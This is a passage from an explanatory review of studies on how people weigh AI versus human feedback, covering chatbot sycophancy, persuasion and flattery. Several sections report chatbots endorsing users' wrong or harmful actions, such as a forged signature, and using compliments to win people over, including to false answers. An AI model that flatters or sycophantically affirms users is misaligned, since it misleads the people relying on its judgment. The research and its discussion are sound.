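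People who waited a minute for AI feedback wrote more complex programs than those who got it immediately, by 0.55 standard deviations, although they didn't spend longer on the task. Morris and Maes suggest that the wait gave them time to think. If a study compared instant AI feedback with slower human feedback, researchers might attribute this improvement to the human source instead of the delay.

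The label's effect is harder to interpret because many people didn't believe the label. At the end of the tutorial, 23 of the 50 people in the third group said they didn't think a human had written their feedback. Morris and Maes had planned to leave such people out of the main comparison. The remaining 27 spent about 16 minutes on each part of the tutorial, while people who waited for feedback labelled as an AI's spent about 12. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations (p = 0.013), which narrowly missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Morris and Maes had set because they were testing five measures of behaviour.

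The 23 people who doubted the human label spent less time on the tutorial than people who knew they were getting AI feedback, by 0.70 standard deviations, and wrote shorter and simpler programs. About a quarter of the doubters said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups. Morris and Maes suggest that people lose interest when they suspect someone is deceiving them, and that an honest AI label may be safer than a human label that students won't believe.

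Leaving the doubters out undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, however. A rough estimate for everyone who saw the human label combines the 27 believers with the 23 doubters:

(27 × 0.61 − 23 × 0.70) / 50 ≈ 0.01 standard deviations

On average, the human label made almost no difference to how long people worked. The same calculation for the complexity of their code gives about −0.24, slightly in the AI label's favour. The 0.61 is for people who believed the label, and they may have differed from the doubters in other ways. The two groups were similar in age, coding experience and opinions of AI, but the researchers asked about belief only after the tutorial. People who had enjoyed the tutorial and worked hard may have been more willing to believe that somebody was reading their code.

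An earlier pilot by Morris and Maes with 25 people had spread widely online. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Morris & Maes (2026)*, complained that people were drawing conclusions about the future of learning from a tiny sample of volunteers aged 20 to 77. In the pilot, people who thought their feedback came from a human spent about twice as long on their code. In the larger experiment, the difference among believers was 28%.

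### Liking feedback and using it

Participants in the larger experiment worked differently depending on the label, but they rated the feedback about equally helpful under every label. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 4.09 for the instant AI, 4.21 for the delayed AI and, among those who believed the assistant was human, 4.44 for the human assistant. These differences could be due to chance.

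*Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which 52 advanced learners of Chinese received identical AI-written comments on an essay. Half believed that an AI had written the comments, and half believed that an experienced teacher had. Comments attributed to the teacher got better ratings on all seven qualities measured, including accuracy and usefulness, but none of these differences was statistically significant. However, the students who thought an AI had written the comments made significantly more changes to their essays, mostly by replacing words or phrases.

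The researchers suggest that these students felt freer to experiment because no teacher was judging them. Perhaps the students also found it easier to swap in an AI's wording without thinking much about it. Counting changes can't distinguish between these explanations, since replacing a good phrase with a worse one also counts as a revision.

This result seems to conflict with Morris and Maes's, where belief in a human was associated with more work, but one experiment counted changes to an essay and the other measured time spent on code. A student might think for ten minutes about a teacher's comment and change one sentence, or accept five of an AI's suggestions in two minutes. Both samples were also small (26 students per group here, if the halves were equal, and 27 believers in Morris and Maes's experiment), so either result could change in a larger sample.

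Researchers need to measure how people rate feedback separately from whether they use it, because people can have good reasons for doing one without the other. The baker might give a chatbot's comment about her rent five out of five, then leave the spreadsheet alone because she can't face renegotiating the lease. She might also resent her colleague's comment about the rent but spend the evening acting on it. Similarly, the Greek teachers' opinions of the algorithm didn't match the marks they gave. Ratings are also a poor way to detect differences when nearly everyone gives a four or a five.

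Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, interviewed people online for a mock job and told them the interviewer was either a human or a computer. The label changed how participants responded to the interviewer but not their reported impressions of it or feelings about the interview, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the effect.

People's ratings and use of feedback don't show whether it improves their work. *Response to Assessment Feedback* (Lipnevich and Smith, 2008) tested this with 464 college students, many more than took part in the 2026 experiments. Some got detailed comments on an essay, which they believed came from either their instructor or a computer, and others got no comments. Morris and Maes report that detailed comments improved the essays whichever source students believed they came from, and that how specific the comments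 were mattered more than grades or praise. Morris and Maes also cite a meta-analysis of 41 studies that found no significant difference in learning between AI and human feedback overall, although students tended to prefer human feedback. Most of those studies changed the feedback as well as its source, so their results don't isolate the effect of the label.

### Whether people changed their minds about their own work

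The experiments on praise give little support to the idea that an AI label adds weight. Fogg and Nass's players rated themselves higher after a computer complimented them, but no comparison group received the same compliments from a person. Yalcin and colleagues varied the source and found that people took less credit for approval from an algorithm than from a person. If that applies to ideas, "this is strong" should raise the baker's confidence less when a chatbot says it than when a colleague does. But the customers accepted into a club in Yalcin's study learned only that they were in, whereas a chatbot also gives reasons.

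The results on criticism are more favourable to the machine, at least when the alternative is a manager the person doesn't know. But Choi and Chao measured whether people thought the decision-maker was fair and would put up with the decision, and employees can do both without thinking any worse of their work. In the scenario about credit for a project, an employee could consider the AI impartial, accept the loss of the bonus and still be certain that the project was hers. Choi and Chao warn that the main danger for companies is resignation, not rebellion, and a resigned employee has stopped arguing but may not agree.

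None of these experiments had people rate their own idea before and after receiving the same verdict under either an AI's or a peer's name. Fogg and Nass came closest on praise, since they asked players how well they thought they had done. The experiments on essays and code used both labels but measured what people did after the feedback. A student who revises a paragraph may now think less of it, or may only expect the teacher to check.

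A change in belief may also lead people to do less work. In focus groups run by Lipnevich and Smith (2009), students said that high grades reduced their motivation and made them see less need to improve, while praise made them feel better without directly helping them learn. Morris and Maes's learners always got corrections along with encouragement, whereas people using a more agreeable model often hear only that their work is good. If the baker hears that from her chatbot and believes it, she may never go back to the spreadsheet.

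## An agreeable adviser in personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether an adviser's verdict changes what people think of their own behaviour. Participants heard that they had been right or wrong in a quarrel with a relative or friend, then rated how right they had been. In one of the three experiments, the same reply appeared under an AI's name or a person's.

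### What "49% more often" means

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and versions of Claude and Gemini, 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. GPT-4o then sorted all the replies into those that plainly approved of what the user had done or planned, those that plainly disapproved, and the rest. The measure leaves out the rest:

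endorsement rate = approving / (approving + disapproving)

The paper's headline result, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is a difference in percentage points. An earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gives endorsement rates of 39% for people and 77% to 94% for the models, whose average was about 87%. The gap is therefore about 48 points, and the models' average rate was about 2.2 times the human rate. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treated the 49% as a ratio, reporting that a model is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm someone's view. That would put the models' average at only 58%.

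The formula leaves out replies that neither plainly approved nor plainly disapproved, which made up 68% of replies from people and 57% to 86% of replies from each model. The results differ when all replies are counted. Every model plainly disapproved much less often than people did (2% to 7% of replies, compared with 19%), but not every model plainly approved more often (11% to 40%, compared with 12%).

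Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so they don't cover the newest models.

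### Is Reddit a fair comparison?

Nearly all the human advice came from Reddit. Professional columnists answered only 39 of the 3,027 requests, and most of the other answers were top-voted comments. Reddit users can be argumentative and may vote for blunt answers. A friend would probably approve more than 39% of the time, so the gap between a chatbot and a friend is probably smaller than 48 points.

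The forum posts are an even worse guide to how people normally respond. The human approval rate for them is 0% only because the researchers chose posts whose top comment condemned the poster.

Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used online workers' judgments as the baseline. This baseline helps because the workers weren't competing for votes, but they were also strangers to the person asking.

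Tests that need no human baseline avoid the problem. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides. With no special instructions, the model found neither side at fault in 25% of the pairs. Some of those verdicts may be fair, since in some quarrels nobody is to blame.

Another of their tests is closer to asking about an idea. The model gave feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user, and GPT-4o judged which feedback was more positive. Excluding ties, GPT-4o chose the feedback given after the remark in 95% of comparisons when the user said they really liked the work, 80% when they said they wrote it, and 2% when they said they really disliked it. The work was the same with and without the remark, so the manners of Reddit users can't explain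 the result. The baker would probably get kinder feedback if she told the chatbot that she loves her plan.

The objection also matters less for the three experiments, because the researchers decided who received approval and who received criticism.

### Hearing that one was right

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. In one, a man tells his parents at a Christmas gathering that his wife is six weeks pregnant, although his brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. She finds out and cries for the rest of Christmas. The forum had condemned the poster in each dispute, while GPT-4o had taken the poster's side.

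Participants read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a critical reply that made the forum's arguments in GPT-4o's style. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how much they agreed that they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The second experiment used the same disputes and added the AI and human labels.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and to be polite in both cases.

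The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, AI or human label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. After criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after approval.

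The effect was smallest for real conflicts, which most resemble asking about one's own plan. People who heard criticism of their real behaviour still rated themselves at about 4.2, just above the middle of the scale, while those criticised in the first experiment rated themselves at about 3.3. This may be because people hold firmer views about quarrels they have lived through, or because the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which more participants may have had a good case.

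None of the experiments had a group that received a neutral reply or no reply, so we can't tell whether approval made people more sure of themselves or criticism made them less sure. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

The critical model in the live chat was also instructed to disapprove of whatever the person had done, so its judgments were no more honest than the agreeable model's. The agreeable model was more realistic, since ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 approved about as often when Cheng and colleagues gave them the same conversations. Switching from an ordinary chatbot to a balanced one would therefore probably change people's judgments less than the table suggests.

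### The same reply from an AI or a person

The second experiment best separates the effect of the label from the effect of the content. Its 801 participants read either an approving or a critical reply and were told that it came from either an AI or another person, though AI wrote all the replies. The supposed human adviser was an anonymous stranger with no stated expertise, so the comparison is between an AI and a peer.

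The content had a large effect. Approval raised people's sense of being in the right by 1.55 points in the statistical model (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.88) and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.04 (0.71 to 1.36). The label had no detectable effect on either rating. It also didn't detectably change the content's effect, so neither praise nor criticism was noticeably more influential when labeled as coming from an AI.

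This rules out a large label effect but not a modest one. When Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with a single peer, people gave advice about 40% more weight if it was labeled as the algorithm's. An increase of that size here would have made the gap between approval and criticism roughly 1.8 points under the AI label and 1.3 under the human label, a difference of half a point. Judging by the confidence interval for the content, the margin of error on that difference is also about half a point, so the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an effect like the one Logg and colleagues found. It would probably have missed an effect as small as the one among the Greek teachers.

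When participants thought a person had written the reply, they rated its quality 0.64 points higher and were more willing to return to that adviser. They also rated their trust in the adviser's competence 0.56 points higher and in its integrity 1.09 points higher. Disbelief in the label therefore probably doesn't explain why it had no effect on their judgments. Aydin and Malle found the same combination of lower trust and equal influence in their legal cases.

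### Did seeing the adviser as objective make it more persuasive?

Cheng and colleagues also asked participants in this experiment how objective the adviser seemed. Whether the adviser approved or criticized made a bigger difference among participants who saw it as more objective, both to how right they felt and to how willing they were to repair the relationship. This seems to support the idea that a reputation for objectivity makes a verdict more persuasive.

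But although the researchers assigned the replies and labels at random, people formed their own beliefs about the adviser's objectivity, and they may have based them on whether they agreed with it. For example, someone who thought the pregnancy announcement was harmless might call an approving adviser objective and a critical one biased.

This alone can produce the pattern, even if the replies change nobody's mind. Suppose half the readers thought all along that they were right and rate themselves 6, while the other half thought they were wrong and rate themselves 2. Suppose also that everyone calls an adviser objective when it agrees with them.

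| | Rating among readers who call the adviser objective | Rating among readers who call the adviser biased |
|---|---|---|
| Approving reply | 6 | 2 |
| Critical reply | 2 | 6 |

Among readers who call the adviser objective, those who got approval rate themselves four points higher than those who got criticism. No adviser in this hypothetical example persuaded anyone, but the gap makes an adviser seen as objective look very persuasive. In the real experiment, the replies changed people's judgments, but agreement between the replies and people's existing views could still explain why the gap was wider among those who saw the adviser as objective.

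The label result is another reason for doubt. If people consider AI more objective than a person, and objectivity adds influence, the AI label should have made the replies more influential. Perhaps participants didn't think the AI was more objective, or their lower trust in it cancelled out any gain from seeming objective.

To test whether perceived objectivity matters, researchers would have to randomly assign what participants believe about the adviser. Before participants read anything, researchers could tell half of them that tests had shown the adviser to reach the same verdict whichever side told the story, and tell the other half that it tends to side with whoever is asking. Within each half, some people would then receive approval and others criticism. If perceived objectivity adds influence, both approval and criticism should move people further when they have been told the adviser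 is consistent.

The researchers would need to ask people how right they felt before and after the reply, and to check that the descriptions changed how objective people thought the adviser was but not how competent. Adding AI and human labels would show whether perceived objectivity matters more when the adviser is labeled as AI.

DiGiuseppe and Robison already did part of this with warnings that made ChatGPT less persuasive, but only for a chatbot that argued against what participants believed.

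It's also unclear whether agreement makes an AI seem more objective. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people rated agreeable models as less biased. But in the written comments Cheng and colleagues examined, 7% of people who got approval and 8% of those who got criticism described the AI as objective or unbiased. Some people evidently thought a model instructed to take their side had given them a neutral opinion.

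### Why people choose the agreeable model

In the three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated approving replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the agreeable AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 participants had short conversations with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to. The agreeable AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI more often said that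 it gave the most objective advice.

So people may choose an agreeable model without thinking it is a better judge. The baker may go back to her chatbot because it is pleasant to talk to, and still know that her colleague is harder to please. But she may forget this more easily when she asks only the chatbot. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* also cites research in which people who talked to agreeable models came away with more extreme and more certain views, and thought themselves more intelligent and empathetic.

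### A model told to put accuracy first

An adviser that always disapproves is a poor alternative to one that always approves. Naveed and Fain tested a more useful one. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini:

- *Accuracy first.* This version judged claims on their merits, pointed out flaws and changed its position only for a good reason. Its instructions also asked it to be respectful and to skip unnecessary praise.
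- *Mildly agreeable.* It began by affirming the user's view and then raised any concerns gently.
- *Strongly agreeable.* It never said that the user was wrong.
- *Ordinary.* It had no instructions about how agreeable to be.

All four versions scored 53% to 54% on a test of general knowledge, but they differed when a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version still answered 82% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for the ordinary version, 45% for the mildly agreeable one and 9% for the strongly agreeable one.

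In the first of two studies, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week or a ban on single-use plastics, with one version of the AI. Participants rated the accuracy-first version lower. On a five-point scale, it scored 3.66 for treating their views respectfully, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable version. Satisfaction with it averaged 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and trust in it averaged 3.73, compared with 4.26. The two agreeable versions got no better ratings than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already so agreeable.

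People changed their opinion in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they talked to. But with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The accuracy-first version may have made people less sure of their opinions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it and 3.6% of those with the ordinary version, though this result is less certain after allowing for the number of outcomes Naveed and Fain tested.

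In the second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Each person wrote a draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from one version of the AI, and made all the revisions themselves. Another AI model then scored the drafts from 0 to 5, without being told who had received which feedback.

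| Version | Average words added | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Mildly agreeable | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.8 | 0.24 |

The accuracy-first version led people to add about eight more words than the mildly agreeable one did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the final emails were not detectably better. After adjustment for first-draft quality, those written with the accuracy-first version scored between 0.13 points lower and 0.18 points higher than those written with the ordinary one. Since the average gain from feedback was only 0.30, the accuracy-first version could still have had a worthwhile advantage that the study missed. The emails were also short complaints about headphones, which leave less for a critic to find than a business plan does.

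Naveed and Fain didn't include a human adviser, so their studies don't test the effect of labeling advice as AI. They also couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, making replies sound like a close friend's had little effect on people's ratings of the AI, which suggests that the disagreement matters more. But a chatty greeting isn't the same as tact, and people might have given better ratings to a tactful model that was just as accurate.

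## Live conversations with a chatbot or another person

Cheng and colleagues attributed AI-written replies to a person, but a real person might have replied differently. Jones and colleagues had people discuss questions with either a chatbot or another participant, so their results combine the effects of the source and the content of the replies.

Participants first answered up to 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. In one question, they had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when somebody in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it into the water. It goes down, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. In the first experiment, students got 49% of the questions right, about the same as if they had guessed.

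Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, whether or not it was correct. The adviser argued for the participant's own answer on two of the first four questions and for the other answer on the remaining two. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

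### A chatbot against a peer

In the fourth experiment, 263 people in the US got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant who had answered the same questions. The instructions called each "an advisor". After each conversation, people learned the correct answer.

People ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the chatbot and 65% of those with a person. These figures overstate how many people changed their minds, because the adviser agreed with them from the start in about two out of five conversations. When people disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, they switched to the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and to a human adviser's answer 50% of the time. On the fifth question, the figures were about 71% and 48%.

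The chatbot was therefore more persuasive even before it had a track record. People may have given it more credit because they could tell it was an AI, but there is weak evidence against this. Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to the chatbot said their adviser was an AI, as did 53% of those who had talked to a person. Among the people with a human adviser, those who took the adviser for an AI and those who didn't were persuaded at similar rates on the fifth question (51% and 47%). This evidence is weak because each group had only about 60 people, which makes the margin of error around 18 points. People may also have guessed what the adviser was from how well it argued.

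The chatbot's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' (a median of 237 characters against 56), and it used calculations or mathematical reasoning in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for human advisers. Even when the researchers had given them the correct answer to defend, human advisers made false statements (one said that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall) in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the chatbot.

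Human advisers also failed to argue for the answer the researchers assigned them in 9% of their conversations, but even when they did argue for it, they won over only 54% of the people who disagreed with them. Having to defend somebody else's opinion doesn't seem to have held them back either. On the fifth question, they succeeded 50% of the time when arguing for their own original answer and 48% when arguing against it.

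These advisers were peers in that they came from the same pool as the people they advised and knew no more about canoes. The baker's colleague knows something about bread, so the chatbot's advantage over her might be smaller.

### What a good record was worth

Some advisers were right on all of the first four questions, and others on only half of them. The table shows how often each kind of adviser changed people's answers. The first column comes from the group whose adviser was right half the time, because advisers on the fifth question were also as likely to argue for a false answer as for a true one.

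| Adviser | First question, no record yet | Fifth question, right half the time so far | Fifth question, right every time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 74% | 55% | 90% |
| Another participant | 50% | 45% | 51% |

A chatbot with a perfect record was much more persuasive than one with a mixed record, but a person's record made hardly any difference to how persuasive they were. A chatbot that had been wrong half the time was still about as persuasive as a person who had always been right.

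Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it more easily than they gain it. The fall from 74% to 55% fits this conclusion and resembles what Dietvorst and colleagues found when people saw a statistical model make mistakes. The evidence for a rise from 74% to 90% is less certain, because the researchers hadn't planned that comparison and the result wasn't statistically significant when they used all the first conversations as the baseline.

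A human adviser's good record may have counted for less because people expect machines to be more consistent than humans. They may put a person's four correct answers down to luck but expect a program that was right four times to be right again. Alternatively, the human advisers' explanations may have weakened the effect of their record. An adviser who answers correctly but explains that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity" doesn't sound reliable. Participants noticed that the always-right advisers of both kinds had seldom been wrong, but a perfect record raised the chatbot's reliability rating from 4.0 to 5.4 out of 7, and the human advisers' only from 3.8 to 4.3.

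Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, also found that people lose trust in chatbots faster than in humans. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for winning them over. Both payments made the contest tougher for the chatbot. Persuaders argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, chosen at random, so without persuasion quiz takers would have chosen the persuader's answer about 50% of the time. They chose it 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, and 59.9% of the time with a human.

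Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. After people confidently resisted one of its false arguments, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Resisting a human's false argument made almost no difference (59.1%, compared with 60.0%).

### A recommendation without an argument

The third experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of the source from the effect of its arguments. Half of the 420 students had conversations with GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. For each question, the others saw only one line stating which answer "the LLM Assistant" gave as correct, with no reasons. The fifth question was always the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always supported the wrong answer. Half of each group learned the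 correct answers as they went along.

| What the student saw | AI right on the first four questions | AI wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with correct answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without correct answers | 38% | 48% |
| One line, with correct answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| One line, without correct answers | 19% | 16% |

*Share of students who gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.*

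Overall, 42% of students gave up a correct answer after a conversation, and 17% did after reading one line. Only the one-line version openly named an LLM as the source, while the conversations were with "an advisor". If the LLM label had been the main reason students changed their answers, the two rates should have been much closer.

The 17% is still well above the roughly 3% the researchers would have expected to switch by chance, so a bare recommendation had some influence. But no group saw the same recommendation attributed to another student, so we can't tell how much of that influence came from attributing it to an AI. The instructions also called the source an "experimental AI assistant", which may sound less reliable than a chatbot people already use. In a conversation, an adviser can also answer objections and pay compliments, as well as give arguments.

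Conversation also helped students tell good advice from bad. Among those who never learned the correct answers, the AI won 81% of disagreements over the first four questions when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. The single line did no better for true answers (25%) than for false ones (32%). The baker can't check a score for her plan if that is all she gets, but if she gets a page of reasons, she has a chance to spot a bad one.

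### An adviser that was always wrong

Students who learned the correct answers relied much less on an AI that was always wrong, while students who didn't learn them relied on it as much as on an AI that was always right. In the third experiment, these students followed the always-wrong AI more often than the always-right one (48% against 38%), but the difference could be due to chance.

The first two experiments showed the same thing with questions students were unsure about. Among 123 students who learned the correct answers, the AI changed their answer to the fifth question 95% of the time if it had always been right and 61% if it had always been wrong. Among 128 students who didn't learn the correct answers, the figures were 90% and 89%.

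This result surprised the researchers. Yaniv and Kleinberger had found that people could judge advisers without feedback, in a study where the advisers gave dates for historical events. Anyone who knows roughly when the United States was founded can tell that an adviser who dates its constitution to 1450 isn't reliable. A choice between two answers reveals less about an adviser's reliability, and a chatbot can make a wrong answer sound reasonable.

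Students resisted some of the false arguments. In their first conversations in these two experiments, before the AI had any track record, it won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Yet the students who resisted its false arguments didn't become more sceptical of the AI. Perhaps they were sure enough of their own answer to keep it, but not sure enough to decide that the AI was unreliable. The baker might likewise correct a wrong rent figure in the chatbot's reply and still trust its sales forecast. Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues reacted differently, but they saw the true outcomes, while the baker doesn't know how the forecast turned out.

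Students who said they had studied physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but they were no harder to persuade than other students. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, which fits the idea that people need to be willing to work through an argument as well as able to.

The always-wrong AI was an extreme case, because the researchers had told it to mislead people and an ordinary chatbot is right about many things. But people who ask about a business plan seldom learn quickly whether the advice was good. If the second shop fails after three years, the baker may blame the chatbot, the landlord or the new supermarket.

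### Longer messages and more claims

GPT-5's messages contained four times as much text as a person's, so it may have been more persuasive because it wrote more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making an AI write as briefly and slowly as a human. People weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

In the first study, people discussed a British policy question with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. Across the studies, AI models moved people's views about 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to a control group that chatted about something unrelated. Ordinary online workers moved them 4.7 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3. The AI averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about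 a minute and a half.

The researchers then limited the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds per message. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, making it exactly as persuasive as debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the 13 groups of humans and AIs in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The average number of accurate claims accounted for less (75%), so making more claims seems to help even when some are false.

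The comparison with ordinary workers is more relevant to this report. The AI led them by 8.2 points when there was no limit on how much it wrote. If the limits reduced that lead by 4.2 points, about 4 points would remain. Length and speed may therefore explain roughly half of a chatbot's advantage over a peer, although the workers and the restricted AI took part in different studies. The rest could come from better arguments or clearer writing. It could also come from people recognising that their partner was an AI, but the researchers didn't ask them what they thought they were talking to.

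Liu and colleagues found weaker evidence that length matters. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and its human rivals wrote 14. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the language, word count no longer had a statistically significant link with success, though emphatic words such as "absolutely" did.

### Flattery

Jones and colleagues also used an AI to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations from their four experiments. Flattery was the tactic most strongly and consistently associated with success when a chatbot disagreed with someone. It covered compliments on a person's intelligence or reasoning, such as "great logic!"

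A compliment late in a conversation may just mean that the person has already given in, so the researchers also analyzed the chatbot's opening message alone, accounting for what the person had said first, including any disagreement. Flattery in that message was associated with 2.49 times the odds of persuading the person. For example, if a chatbot without flattery would persuade 60 people in 100, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 2.49 gives 3.7, or about 79 people in 100.

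That is a large difference, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so the chatbot may have complimented people who already sounded easy to persuade in ways their measures missed. Human coders also agreed only moderately on what counted as flattery. Gentleness in general wasn't associated with success, since chatbots that began by conceding that a mistake was understandable ("I see why you'd think that, but...") won less often, perhaps because they did this with people who were resisting.

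Flattery can't explain why the chatbot beat human advisers in the fourth experiment. GPT-5 flattered people in about 8% of conversations, compared with 3.4% for human advisers and 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Even if a compliment raised success by 19 points, as in the example, flattering people in about five more conversations per 100 would add only one point to the chatbot's lead.

These chatbots used flattery to change people's minds, whereas the agreeable models that Cheng and colleagues studied mostly confirmed what people already thought. The baker may therefore need to be wary of compliments even when the chatbot criticises her plan. If it calls her a sharp thinker and then says she should drop the corner site, the compliment is no evidence about the site.

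### Better ratings, similar donations

Maier and colleagues entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. Some first discussed this with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told everyone what kind of adviser they had. After exclusions, 572 people remained, including those who gave the advice.

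People rated the chatbot's advice as more convincing than the human advisers', by 0.91 standard deviations. On seven-point scales, they also rated the chatbot as more trustworthy (5.64 against 4.35) and more inclined to agree with and reassure them (5.68 against 4.81). Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The differences between these amounts were not statistically significant.

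The two advisers recommended much the same thing, which may be explanation enough. When they named an amount, the chatbot's average was £36.70 and the human advisers' £35.90. The chatbot named one in 64% of conversations and people in 33%. Suppose everyone would have given £30.40 without advice, and moved 39% of the way towards any amount an adviser named, which is the average weight of advice that Bailey and colleagues found. The expected increases would be:

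- Chatbot: 0.64 × 0.39 × (£36.70 − £30.40) ≈ £1.60
- Human adviser: 0.33 × 0.39 × (£35.90 − £30.40) ≈ £0.70

The difference is less than £1, but the margin of error for comparing the two advisers was about £5.40. The experiment would not have detected a difference even if people had given the chatbot's suggestions 50% more weight than the other adviser's. So the result doesn't show that people ignored the advice or treated the two sources alike.

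When the researchers asked the chatbot directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it named far smaller amounts, apparently because it adapted to the person it was talking to. Few people heard an independent opinion, which might have moved them further or annoyed them. By Cheng and colleagues' measure, 87% of the chatbots affirmed what the person meant to do, compared with 47% of human advisers. This comparison is fairer than one with Reddit and still shows a large gap, though human advisers openly challenged people in only 3% of conversations.

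People's average confidence in their decision was 82.7 out of 100 after talking to the chatbot, 83.4 after talking to a person and 78.7 without advice, but these differences could be due to chance. The results therefore don't show whether an adviser who mostly agrees makes people surer of their decision, even if they don't change it.

The last study by Hackenburg and colleagues counts against a further possibility, that conversation doesn't affect what people do with their money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and talking to an AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. But the researchers had told that AI to persuade people to give, whereas ChatGPT-5.5 was told only to discuss the decision. It is also easier to part with some of £1 than with some of £97, even if people have only a chance of winning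 the £97 in a lottery.

### Ratings, answers and actions

The experiments show that people's ratings of a chatbot don't reliably predict how much it influences them. Students who learned that their AI had been wrong four times rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but it still changed their answer to the fifth question 61% of the time. People deciding about the £97 thought highly of the chatbot's advice, but the experiment detected no difference between what they gave and what others gave. If the baker says her chatbot is convincing, that is weak evidence that it has changed her opinion of the corner site, and weaker evidence that she will sign the lease.

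A changed answer may not lead to action either. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, and they asked their questions again immediately after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' political views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

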